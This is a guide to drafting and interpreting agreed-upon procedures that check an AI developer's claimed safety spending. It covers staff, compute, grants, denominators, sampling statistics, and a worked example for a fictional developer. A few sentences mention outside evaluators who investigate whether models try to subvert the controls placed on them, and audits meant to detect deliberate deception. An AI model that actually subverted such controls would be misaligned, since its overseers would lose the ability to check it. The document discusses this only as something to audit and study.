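### When the work needs AI specialists

An accountant can compare names with payroll, but may need a specialist to extract chip-hours from a computing cluster's logs, or to tell whether a log records the chips a job reserved or the chips it used. The specialist would be a *practitioner's expert*, someone from another field whose work the practitioner uses. The IAASB's examples are a lawyer who helps design a procedure about a contract and a chemist who measures toxins in grain.

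A specialist is more useful at the drafting stage than later, because they can help write a rule based on project codes or file names that an accountant can then apply. They can't turn a disputed judgment, such as whether a training run "was safety research", into a finding.

A practitioner who uses an expert has to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, agree with them on the work, and determine whether they did what was agreed and whether the findings adequately describe the results. The practitioner remains solely responsible for the findings. If the engagement partner can't be involved enough to accept that responsibility, the practitioner can leave out the procedures that need the expert, and the engaging party can hire the expert separately.

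In January 2026 the IAASB (2026) tightened these rules. ISRS 4400 already required practitioners to evaluate the expert, but it had no rule for what happens if the expert falls short. A new paragraph, 29A, bars practitioners from using an expert who lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity is under threats that the practitioner can't reduce to an acceptable level. It applies to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026, regardless of when the parties agree the terms, so a letter signed in November for work starting in January would probably come under the new rule.

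The ban could make AI specialists hard to find. Brundage and colleagues observe that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that develop it. It would be difficult to accept an expert who had a large stake in the developer or had helped prepare the schedule. In its guidance on assurance, the IAASB similarly notes that the threat to objectivity may be impossible to deal with if the expert played a significant role in preparing the information. Practitioners should therefore ask about shareholdings and past employment before accepting the job.

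### The alternatives

A developer that wants a conclusion on its total could first publish a definition and then commission a review or an examination against it. An outsider would then have tested the definition. This takes longer, and a developer with a self-serving definition might not find a firm willing to accept it.

A *private consulting report* suits a developer that doesn't yet know what it spends on safety, though outsiders usually can't use the report. The consultant can recommend cost codes and point out bad records, whereas the findings in a procedures report don't include recommendations. ISRS 4400 lets one firm provide both findings and recommendations under a single engagement letter if it keeps the recommendations clearly separate.

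For continuing oversight, a board could set up internal audit, a team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a mixed model in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. They link it to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for board-level responsibility for assurance about how a company manages serious risks. A procedures report on spending could inform internal audit's work but wouldn't provide that assurance.

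*Technical assessors inside the company* look at the safety work itself. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named four outside organisations to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. None of the four has announced an assessment of spending.

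These assessors can draw conclusions, but OpenAI keeps considerable control. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI declined, and a commissioner of a procedures report could usefully ask for the same disclosure.

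Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and said it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that OpenAI hadn't kept the promise but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced the company to start it.

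Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system with four AI Assurance Levels. A level 1 audit examines one AI system over a few weeks or months, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A level 2 audit also covers company practices, takes months, and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors would normally see records of how the company allocates compute only from level 2 upward. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect deliberate deception and could cost several million dollars a year, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible yet. All these costs are very rough estimates.

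The paper predicts that auditors at the lower levels will mostly have to take claims about compute on trust. A procedures report could be more informative on that narrow point, though it couldn't rule out hidden computing that was never logged.

### First step or postponement

The case for commissioning a report now is that it doesn't require the industry to agree on a definition of safety spending. The developer has to produce records that match its own definition, and may discover that it can't. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders do little to check specific claims about AI safety, partly because companies' claims are so vague. A procedures report needs a claim precise enough to check. If several developers published such reports, a standard-setter could compare their definitions and see which ones accountants could apply.

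The case against the engagement is that a developer with a signed report has less reason to accept anything stricter. Each year it builds more systems and past figures around its own definition of safety spending, which makes a common definition more expensive to adopt. Some readers will also mistake the report for assurance. Brundage and colleagues warn, about audits in general, that narrow scopes can let companies meet commitments in form but not in substance. Spending reports are prone to this because matching figures to payroll is much simpler than obtaining evidence that the work made a model safer.

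Which case is stronger depends on what the developer would otherwise do. A procedures report is an improvement if the developer would otherwise repeat an unexplained percentage, as developers have mostly done so far, but it causes delay if the developer was about to publish a definition and seek assurance. The developer can manage the risk of postponing assurance by publishing its full definition with the report, repeating the same procedures each year and setting a date for seeking assurance. A commissioner that can't get the developer to commit to publishing the definition should probably not go ahead with a public report.

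| Situation | Sensible decision |
| --- | --- |
| The developer can't list the costs it counts as safety spending | Commission advice first |
| The definition is in writing, the records are sound and a funder will analyse the findings itself | Commission or accept a procedures report |
| Most of the total comes from an estimate | Limit the report to costs with proper records, or decline |
| The developer wants to show the public that its total is right | Publish the definition, then seek assurance |
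| The developer drops a check after seeing exceptions | Restore the check or withdraw |
| The user wants to know whether the safety work is effective | Use technical assessors |

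## Turning "safety spending" into procedures that can be performed

Whoever drafts the procedures has to decide in advance what counts as safety spending, usually by naming a record that the practitioner can look up.

### Verbs and other wording

The IAASB lists eight verbs that may be acceptable in a procedure: confirm, compare, agree, trace, inspect, inquire, recalculate and observe. They describe actions that another accountant could repeat. "Evaluate", "analyse", "examine", "test" and "discuss" are too imprecise alone, so a procedure that uses one must also specify what the practitioner will do and how much of it. For example, "Discuss the compute allocation with management" does not specify which managers the practitioner will ask or what the questions are.

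A procedure can start with a verb from the list and still leave the practitioner to decide which costs count as safety spending, as in "Inspect each invoice to determine whether the cost relates to safety." Two accountants could read the same invoice for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and disagree about whether the work was for safety or for a more reliable product.

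Some procedures are unsuitable however the parties word them. The PCAOB's examples in AT 201 include obtaining an understanding of a subject, evaluating another party's competence, and interpreting documents outside the practitioner's expertise. Reading a research plan to decide whether a training run was safety work would probably fall into the last group. Merely reading the developer's claim doesn't count as a procedure under AT 201 either.

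Findings need equally precise wording. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the practitioner compares classification codes in product test documents with those on a computer printout. The practitioner may report that all the codes matched except for those listed, but not that the codes "appeared to comply". Many safety spending procedures would take the same form.

Vague wording is also a legal risk for the firm. Will warns accountants in *SSAE 19 Changes the Landscape for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* that such wording lets readers infer a broader scope than the procedures had. Will also says the report shouldn't describe the engagement's purpose as determining whether the subject matter met specified criteria, because practitioners can't express such a conclusion. "To assist the funder in evaluating the schedule" would be a safer statement of purpose than "to determine whether the schedule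 follows the developer's definition".

### Replacing the judgment with a record

A procedure should refer to something the practitioner can observe, such as a team code in the personnel system, a tag on a computing job or a clause in a contract. The practitioner compares each code or tag with an agreed list.

The developer draws up the list of codes it counts as safety spending. The report should include this list, because readers have no other way to find out what the developer counted. Each code needs a short description, since readers won't know what a code such as "RS-114" means. The report should attribute these descriptions to the developer, because the practitioner hasn't checked them.

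This comparison is worth little if the developer assigned the codes after choosing the total it wanted. To look for this, the practitioner can inspect the system's change history and report every listed code created or reassigned after a set date, such as the start of the financial year.

The codes cover only whether a cost belongs on the schedule. Separate procedures have to compare the amounts with payroll, invoices or the ledger.

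### Staff

The practitioner needs the payroll register and a record of which team each employee was on and when. For each employee on the schedule, they compare each month-end team code with the list, recalculate the pay for the months with a listed code, and compare the result with the schedule. The most likely exception is an employee who changed teams in June but appears on the schedule for the whole year.

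The procedure should also define "pay" by naming the ledger accounts to include. Epoch AI includes share-based pay in its breakdowns of AI companies' expenses, and a schedule that did the same could show a much higher staff cost than one limited to salaries.

The practitioner still hasn't tested what these people worked on. An engineer assigned to the alignment team's code who spent the spring fixing a product still counts in full. Timesheets, which some research grants use, would be more direct evidence of the work, but the practitioner would be relying on employees' own entries.

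Staff records may also miss much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Agents run on compute, so a developer that used them instead of hiring safety researchers could expand its safety work without raising its staff costs. The procedures should state which category agent costs belong in, so that the developer doesn't count them under both staff and compute.

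Wilmers and colleagues also describe employees monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. A developer could classify that work as safety oversight or ordinary management, so the code list has to specify which.

### Compute

Compute is harder to check because a developer may run huge numbers of jobs on chips that many teams share. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of everything its chips do. The entry for a research job would include its owner, chip type, chip-hours, time window, code, datasets, and links to any agents it started. The database is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown in research that makes AI more capable, but it would also suit a spending check if the developer tagged each job with its project.

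The practitioner could then do three things:

- compare the total chip-hours in the log with the cloud providers' invoices and, for chips the developer owns, with a record of installed capacity
- compare the tag on each job on the schedule with the list of safety tags
- recalculate the cost as chip-hours multiplied by a price that the procedure specifies

Chip-hours on different chips aren't equivalent, so Dean and Larsen would convert them all to one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion ratios. Suppose safety teams use 1,000 hours on old chips while everyone else uses 1,000 hours on new chips that are three times as powerful. Safety teams account for 50% of the raw hours but 25% of the converted hours. The practitioner can apply a published conversion table but shouldn't have to choose one.

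The drafters also need a rule for idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A developer that spreads this cost over all its projects will report more safety spending than one that leaves it out.

Likely exceptions include jobs with no tag, tags changed after the job ran, and jobs that an agent started under the wrong project. But a correct tag doesn't prove that the job was safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply, and they warn that companies may misclassify it without explicit deception.

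They suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. This would work well in a procedures report. The practitioner would draw the sample and attach the developer's description of each project, and technical readers could judge whether the work sounds like safety research.

### Outside grants and contractors

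Payments to outsiders are the easiest costs to check, because another party has its own record of them. The practitioner compares the payee, date and amount with the bank statement and inspects the signed agreement for a particular clause, such as one limiting the money to "research on the safety of AI systems". They can also ask recipients to confirm what they received, since the PCAOB lists confirmation with third parties among its examples of appropriate procedures.

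Likely exceptions include a three-year grant that the developer listed on the schedule in full after paying only the first instalment, payments made by an affiliated foundation, and free computing credits that the developer valued at the price it charges customers.

The procedure should quote the clause, because deciding whether differently worded clauses mean the same thing may take a lawyer. The procedure also doesn't test what the recipient did with the money. Under a single agreement, for example, a contractor may have written some training examples that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and others that taught it to write better marketing copy.

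### Shared overheads

Rent, legal work, computer security and other shared costs can add a lot to a developer's safety total. In Epoch AI's breakdown of MiniMax's expenses for the first three quarters of 2025, $86 million of the $314 million was neither compute nor staff. Some of that may not be overhead, but a developer that allocated a generous share of a category this large to safety could raise its total considerably.

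For a shared cost such as rent, the record is the developer's allocation formula. If the developer allocates rent by headcount, the practitioner traces the rent to the ledger and the safety and total headcounts to the personnel system, then recalculates rent × safety staff ÷ all staff. The practitioner might find that the two headcounts come from different months, or that the rent includes an office the developer has already charged to a safety team.

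No procedure can establish that headcount was a fair basis for allocating overheads. The choice of basis matters most for computer security, which protects customer data and trade secrets as well as protecting a model from theft. The schedule should therefore show allocated overheads on a separate line, so that a reader who distrusts the formula can subtract them. If the parties leave overheads unchecked, the practitioner can state in the report that it doesn't cover them, as the IAASB suggests for similar cases.

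### Choosing the denominator

Developers often prefer to publish a percentage, so the procedures have to cover the denominator as well as the safety figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Safety work took about 6% of research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of all the company's compute, including compute used outside research and development, could be quite different.

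An example disclosure by Dean and Larsen shows how far the choice can move the result. Their imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse and 21% for serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. If all the other research is safety research, the company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

- safety research as a share of all compute: 4%
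- safety research as a share of research compute: 6%
- safety research and classifiers as a share of compute in use: 9%
- classifiers as a share of compute for serving customers: 19%

The source of extra safety compute also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. Safety's share of total compute would rise by the same amount either way, so a reader can't tell from that percentage whether the developer is slowing down.

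Ideally, the developer reports separate amounts for safety research, capabilities research, customers and idle capacity, and the practitioner traces each one to the log. Readers can then calculate whichever percentage they need. If the developer insists on a single percentage, the procedure should list everything the denominator includes.

### Budgets, prices and periods

A published figure may be a budget, a commitment or an amount already spent, and these can differ greatly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was under $9 billion. A developer that counted a share of its commitments as safety spending could publish a very large figure before paying for any of the work.

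A template for American defence contract auditors, *Activity Code 28000 Application of Agreed Upon Procedures* (2012), requires procedures to be specific, subject to measurable criteria and possible to perform without an audit opinion. Its example is to compare the labour rates a contractor proposed with its actual year-end rates, category by category, and report any differences. For safety spending, the practitioner could compare the approved budget for each project code with the amount in the ledger and report both, so readers could see whether the developer spent what it had planned.

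Compute also has to be priced before it can be counted as spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, because some developers mainly rent from other companies. A chip-hour could therefore be priced at the rent on the invoice, the running cost and depreciation of an owned chip, or an internal rate that the finance department charges teams. Ten million chip-hours cost $20 million at $2 each and $50 million at $5. A practitioner who only recalculates the multiplication would find no exception in either case, so the procedure should also include tracing the price to an invoice or a cost calculation. Showing chip-hours alongside dollars helps readers compare years, since a developer could do more safety work for less money if chips became cheaper.

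The period should normally be a full financial year, which makes it easier to compare the schedule with the audited accounts. A single week could fall just before a launch, when safety testing is unusually heavy, or during a large training run that makes safety's share look small. If the parties choose a shorter period, they should fix the dates before anyone sees the figures. They also need a rule for costs that span the year end, such as work done in December but invoiced in January.

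### Selecting items and setting thresholds

If a developer made 40 grants, the practitioner can check them all, but checking every computing job is probably impractical. The PCAOB accepts sampling if the parties agree on the parameters first. The procedure should specify the full list the sample comes from, the number of items and the selection method, and the practitioner should select the items. For compute, the practitioner might reasonably check the 25 most expensive jobs and a random 50 of the rest, because a few large training runs could account for most of the cost.

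If 3 of the 50 randomly selected jobs have no safety tag, the practitioner reports that as the finding. They shouldn't say that about 6% of all the jobs have the same problem, because that would be a conclusion about jobs they didn't check. The IAASB suggests recording the selected items' identifying details, such as date and order number, so that someone else could find them again.

Thresholds for exceptions need particular care when the developer is the client. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the engaging party sets any threshold under the American rules, and the practitioner has to agree to apply it. A developer that hires the practitioner can therefore propose how large an error must be before the practitioner reports it.

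A threshold for each item can also hide many small errors in the same direction. Suppose the schedule overstates the pay of 400 employees by $9,000 each and the threshold is $10,000. The practitioner would report no exceptions, although the staff total is $3.6 million too high. Reporting the net total of all differences, including those below the threshold, solves this. Classification should have no threshold, so that the practitioner reports every cost with an unlisted code.

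### Costs left out

Procedures that start from the schedule can find only costs that shouldn't be on it. To find costs missing from it, the practitioner has to take every ledger entry, employee and computing job with a listed code and trace it to the schedule.

A developer can exaggerate its safety spending by omitting costs. If it leaves costs out of last year's total, the spending appears to grow. If it leaves costs out of the denominator, for example those of a rented cluster that only product teams use, the percentage spent on safety rises. Comparing the log with all the cloud invoices should expose a missing cluster, provided the practitioner gets the list of providers from the accounts payable ledger and not from the team that prepared the schedule. Refunds and credits need the same check, because omitting them overstates the cost.

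None of these procedures will find safety work recorded under a project code that the developer left off the list. The practitioner could search the names of all project codes for agreed words, such as "safety", "alignment" and "misuse", and report any matches that aren't on the list. The developer may have good reasons for excluding them, which it can give in the report.

### Faulty procedures and corrected versions

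The appendices in this table stand for lists that the parties would agree on and attach to the report.

| Faulty procedure | Problem | Corrected version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determine whether each cost relates to safety | Accountants could reach different answers | Compare the project code on each line with the list in Appendix A. Report every line whose code is not on the list |
| Review staff costs for reasonableness | "Review" suggests limited assurance, and people disagree about what is reasonable | Compare the pay on each staff line with the payroll register for the same person and months. Report each difference over $500 and the net total of all differences |
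| Verify that safety teams received the promised compute | "Verify" suggests assurance, and the promise may be unclear | Add up the chip-hours logged each quarter by the teams in Appendix B. Compare each total with the budget dated 15 January |
| Test a sample of computing jobs | No sample size, method or comparison | Select 50 jobs from the year's log with a random number generator. Compare the tag on each with Appendix A |
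| Discuss the cost of the shared cluster with finance | No named person or questions | Ask the finance director the questions in Appendix C and obtain written answers. Recalculate the cost using the formula in Appendix D |
| Evaluate whether grants funded genuine safety research | Requires a technical judgment about other people's work | Compare each payee and amount with the bank statement. Inspect each agreement for the clause in Appendix E and list those without it |
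| Report any significant omissions | "Significant" has no agreed size | List every ledger entry that has an Appendix A code but is not on the schedule, with its amount |
| Confirm that safety receives about 20% of compute | "About" has no limits, and there is no denominator or period | Divide the year's chip-hours under Appendix A tags by all chip-hours in the log, including idle time. Report both totals and the percentage to one decimal place |

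The standards differ slightly on some of these words. The IAASB advises against "we verify" in findings, but in one of the PCAOB's example procedures, the practitioner is to "verify" that two percentages agree. That wording does little harm because the procedure names both percentages.

### Objective tests and what readers mean by safety

The corrected versions are easier to repeat but further from what most readers want to know, which is how much the developer spends on making its AI less dangerous. A team code shows only which part of the organisation an employee belongs to. Reading each project's research plan would get closer to the answer, but two people might then classify the same project differently.

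Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, which tries to define the work that AI companies would have to limit in a slowdown. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way and that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but it would also stop companies from using their remaining compute for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore propose a narrower definition and accept that its boundaries are fuzzy. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work.

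A developer could apply the same caution to its schedule by leaving out any work that also makes its models more useful. Dean and Larsen count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This rule would make the total harder to inflate, but it could exclude a lot of valuable research. For instance, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

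It would be better to show two subtotals, one for teams and projects that the developer says do only safety work and another for mixed work. The practitioner would check each against its own code list, and readers could decide whether to add them together. A developer could still raise the first subtotal by moving product engineers into a safety team, but repeating the procedures each year and listing every change to the codes would make such moves visible.

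Technical assessors should judge whether work tagged as safety deserves the tag. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor measurements such as its compute allocation, and those evaluators could also judge the tags.

### Handling confidential details

Precise procedures can reveal salaries, unreleased projects and the size of a developer's computing clusters. If the practitioner can't describe the procedures or findings without confidential information, the IAASB suggests consulting colleagues, a professional body or another practitioner, or taking legal advice. It doesn't suggest omitting a finding.

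Careful drafting can avoid much of the difficulty with confidentiality. The report can use employee numbers instead of names and give the staff total without individual salaries. For a secret project, it can use a neutral code and a general description, such as "tests of a model's ability to assist cyberattacks". If the developer won't publish its total compute, the practitioner can trace the underlying amounts privately and report only the percentages and what each denominator includes. The parties should agree on these substitutions before the work starts, so that the developer can't use confidentiality to hide an exception.

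The code list is the one thing a public report can't omit. If the developer considers even a general description of its codes too sensitive to publish, the practitioner should restrict the report to users who are allowed to see the list.

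## A worked example and what its findings establish

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer that claims to have spent $300 million on safety last year, or 15% of its $2.0 billion of research and development spending. An investor asks for evidence, so Larkfield hires an accounting firm to carry out agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400. The purpose is to assist the investor in evaluating Larkfield's safety spending schedule, which has three lines:

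| Line | How Larkfield calculates it | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 300 people, at an average of $300,000 | $90 million | 30% |
| Compute | 60 million chip-hours at $3 | $180 million | 60% |
| Outside payments | Grants and contracts | $30 million | 10% |
| Total | | $300 million | 100% |

Larkfield also has a written rule for what belongs on the schedule. A person counts if their team code is on a list of safety teams. A computing job counts if it carries a safety tag, and an outside payment counts if Larkfield made it for safety research. The rule doesn't mention jobs that carry both a safety tag and another tag.

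### The procedures and findings

In its model reports, the IAASB sets out each procedure next to its finding. The same part of Larkfield's report might look like this:

| | Procedures | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Add up the amounts on the schedule and compare the sum with the published total. Compare the research and development figure with the audited accounts. Recalculate the percentage to one decimal place. | The amounts add up to $300 million, the published total. The research and development figure of $2.0 billion agrees with the audited accounts. The percentage is 15.0%. |
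| 2 | Select 60 of the 300 people on the schedule with a random number generator. Compare each person's team code at year end with the list in Appendix A. | 54 of the 60 people had a code on the list. 6 did not. Appendix C gives their employee numbers and codes. |
| 3 | Compare the chip-hours on the schedule with the computing log, and the hourly rate with the cloud provider's invoices. Compare the tags on every job with the list in Appendix B, and report the chip-hours of jobs that also carry a tag from outside the list. | The log has 60 million chip-hours for these jobs, and the rate of $3 agrees with the invoices. Every job carries a tag on the list. Jobs totalling 15 million chip-hours also carry the tag "product release". |
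| 4 | Select every outside payment of $1 million or more. Compare the payee and amount with the signed contract and the bank records. | 12 payments, totalling $24 million, were for $1 million or more. All 12 agree with the contracts and bank records. |

The practitioner traced $204 million of the $300 million (68%) to a record of the amount. This comprised the $180 million of compute and $24 million of outside payments. Another $6 million was in payments too small for the practitioner to select.

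The remaining $90 million is staff cost, which nobody compared with payroll. The practitioner sampled 60 employees and checked their team codes but not their pay. A reader who sees that employees were sampled could easily miss this gap, because the report doesn't list checks that the parties left out.

### The total and the denominator

Adding up the schedule checks only Larkfield's arithmetic. If Larkfield had entered $90 million for staff when the payroll register showed $70 million, the three lines would still add up to $300 million and the practitioner would have no discrepancy to report.

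The comparison with the audited accounts is more useful. An auditor has examined the research and development expense as part of the financial statements, so Larkfield couldn't have picked a smaller denominator to improve its percentage. The accounts have no line for safety, so the audit doesn't support the safety spending figure in the numerator.

The procedures also don't check whether the whole $300 million is part of the $2.0 billion, as "15% of research and development" implies. Larkfield might have recorded its grants to outside researchers under general administration. If all $30 million of outside payments were recorded there, only $270 million of the schedule would be research and development spending, which is 13.5%. If Larkfield instead added the $30 million to the denominator, the share would be $300 million out of $2.03 billion, or 14.8%. The investor can find out by asking which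 ledger account each line of the schedule came from.

### The staff codes

Another firm that looked up the same 60 employee numbers should also find 54 people with a listed code and 6 without one. The finding therefore establishes how well Larkfield applied its own rule to those 60 people on one day of the year.

A team code doesn't show what any of them worked on, and a year-end code doesn't show which team they were on in March.

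Larkfield's management might say that four of the six joined safety teams in December and that the personnel department had not yet updated their codes. The practitioner could include this in the report as management's explanation. But unless a procedure covered the transfer letters, the investor would have only Larkfield's word and would have to decide whether to count six exceptions or two.

### What the sample suggests about everyone else

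The practitioner did not look up the other 240 people on the schedule. The investor can still estimate how many of them lack a listed code, because the practitioner chose the 60 at random.

Six exceptions in 60 is a rate of 10%, but a different random 60 might have contained four or nine. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. Statisticians construct it so that, over many samples, the range includes the true rate at least 95% of the time. For six exceptions in 60, the exact binomial method gives these limits:

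- *Lower limit, 3.8%.* If this were the true rate, a sample of 60 would contain six or more exceptions only 2.5% of the time.
- *Upper limit, 20.5%.* If this were the true rate, a sample of 60 would contain six or fewer exceptions only 2.5% of the time.

The true rate is therefore plausibly anywhere from roughly 4% to 21%, which is about 11 to 62 of the 300 people.

That range is slightly too wide, because the binomial method assumes an infinite population and the practitioner has already checked a fifth of this one. The hypergeometric method accounts for the size of the population. RDocumentation, a website with manuals for the statistical language R, describes a tool for choosing audit sample sizes that offers both methods. They give similar answers when the sample is a small part of a large population. For Larkfield, the hypergeometric method gives 13 to 58 people, or 4.3% to 19.3%. The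 investor would probably make the same decision with either range.

A clean sample would not have shown that all 300 codes were right. If a proportion p of the people on the schedule lack a listed code, the chance that a random 60 includes none of them is about (1 − p)^60. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

- (1 − p)^60 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

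A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the sample size, which here gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. People who monitor the safety of medicines use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, a side effect's absence from a trial doesn't mean the drug never causes it. For Larkfield, the shortcut gives 15 people and the hypergeometric method gives 13.

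The 4.9% is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the top of the range. The 4% to 21% interval splits that risk between the two ends. Auditors often use one-sided limits because they mainly want to know how high the error rate could be. The limits below come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's guide to audit sampling and applies to large populations.

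| Sample size | Exceptions | Rate in the sample | One-sided 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 23.9% |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 16.4% |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |

Nobody checked management's explanation for four of the six exceptions, yet accepting it would cut the upper limit from 18.8% to 10.2%.

All these calculations depend on how the practitioner chose the sample. If Larkfield's finance department had picked the 60 names, the investor could infer nothing about the other 240, even from a perfect result.

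### Who makes the inference

The practitioner reports six exceptions in 60 and draws no conclusion from them. Under paragraph 4 of ISRS 4400, the engaging party and other intended users "draw their own conclusions" from the work. The 4% to 21% range is therefore the investor's inference, and the investor shouldn't attribute it to the accounting firm.

In a brochure on agreed-upon procedures for loan portfolios, KPMG (2023) offers to sample pools of similar loans statistically and extrapolate the results to the whole pool. For more varied loans, it may choose the sample at random or deliberately, and it reports the results factually. Extrapolation is easiest to reconcile with ISRS 4400 if the parties write the formula and confidence level into the procedure, because any firm would then calculate the same interval from the same sample. Larkfield's procedures contain no such formula.

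Regulators can also use statistics to set sample sizes. The US fuel rules in *Attestation Engagements* (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) require gasoline manufacturers to arrange agreed-upon procedures on their records. An outside accountant doing this work must follow SSAE 19. When a procedure calls for a representative sample from 66 or more items, the standard sample is 29 items chosen at random.

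The sample size of 29 probably comes from an alternative method in the same rules. That method requires 95% confidence, an expected error rate of zero and a maximum tolerable error rate of 10%. If 10% of the items were wrong, a random sample of 28 would contain no errors 5.2% of the time and a random sample of 29 only 4.7% of the time, so 29 is the smallest sample that brings the risk of finding no errors below 5%. The auditor still only reports the findings for each procedure, including any values that don't agree, to the Environmental Protection Agency.

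Larkfield's staff list would do badly by that standard. Its sample of 60 is about twice the size the fuel rules require, but with six exceptions, the true exception rate could plausibly be well above 10%.

### Compute with two tags

The log and the invoices support the calculation of 60 million chip-hours × $3 = $180 million. The invoices come from another company, but Larkfield produced the log and the tags in it.

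Jobs with both a safety tag and a product-release tag used 15 million chip-hours, a quarter of the total, and cost $45 million. They aren't exceptions, because Larkfield's rule requires only a safety tag. The practitioner reports the second tag as a fact and leaves the investor to decide whether it matters.

The tags don't show what each job was for. Some jobs may have tested a new model for dangerous abilities before release, which most people would count as safety work. Others may have been ordinary training runs for a product, tagged as safety because the training data included a few examples of refusing harmful requests.

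The investor could ask Larkfield to describe the largest of these jobs and say when it tagged each one as safety work. If most were tests for dangerous abilities and were tagged from the start, the investor would have good reason to count them in full.

### The outside payments

For each of the 12 payments, the practitioner compared the payee and amount with a signed contract and a bank record. Because the bank produced those records, this comparison is the report's best evidence that money left the company.

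But the procedure didn't require the practitioner to check what the contracts were for. A $2 million contract for a marketing event would have agreed with the bank records just as well as a $2 million grant for research on AI deception. So although this line has the strongest evidence that Larkfield spent the money, the findings contain no evidence that the money went to safety.

The rule of three doesn't apply because the practitioner selected payments by size. Junior managers may approve small payments with less paperwork, which would make errors more common in those payments. But checking the largest payments limits how much money the rest could involve. Even if every payment under $1 million were invalid, Larkfield's total would fall by only $6 million, to $294 million, or 14.7% of research and development spending.

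### The reader's arithmetic

With the findings in hand, the investor can replace Larkfield's choices with others and recalculate the percentage.

| Choice | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept Larkfield's figures | $300 million ÷ $2.0 billion | 15% |
| Leave out all compute with two tags | ($300 million − $45 million) ÷ $2.0 billion = $255 million ÷ $2.0 billion | 12.75% |
| Count half of the compute with two tags | ($300 million − $22.5 million) ÷ $2.0 billion = $277.5 million ÷ $2.0 billion | 13.9% |
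| Use Larkfield's total costs of $5 billion as the denominator | $300 million ÷ $5 billion | 6% |
| Leave out all compute with two tags and use total costs | $255 million ÷ $5 billion | 5.1% |

Counting half of each job is a compromise, since the log contains no evidence that these jobs were 50% safety work. The investor should treat 13.9% as a test of how sensitive the answer is to how these jobs are counted. Leaving out every job with two tags is at least a rule that the investor could apply to another developer.

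The staff exceptions make much less difference. At the average cost of $300,000, the six people account for $1.8 million. If 10% of all 300 people shouldn't be on the schedule, the overstatement is $9 million, and the percentage falls from 15% to about 14.6%. At the top of the hypergeometric range, 58 people shouldn't be on it, so the overstatement is $17.4 million and the percentage falls to 14.1%. The overstatement would be larger than these estimates if the people without a listed code were unusually well paid.

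A very sceptical investor could remove the $45 million of compute, the $17.4 million of staff and the $6 million of small payments, leaving $231.6 million, or 11.6% of research and development spending. Actual safety spending could be lower still, because the calculation relies on unchecked pay figures and on the assumption that the 12 large payments were for safety.

Together, these deductions still matter less than the choice of denominator. Research and development is 40% of Larkfield's costs, so measuring safety spending against all costs instead of research and development alone cuts the percentage by 60%. The practitioner compared only the research and development figure with the accounts, so the investor would have to look up the $5 billion in total costs separately.

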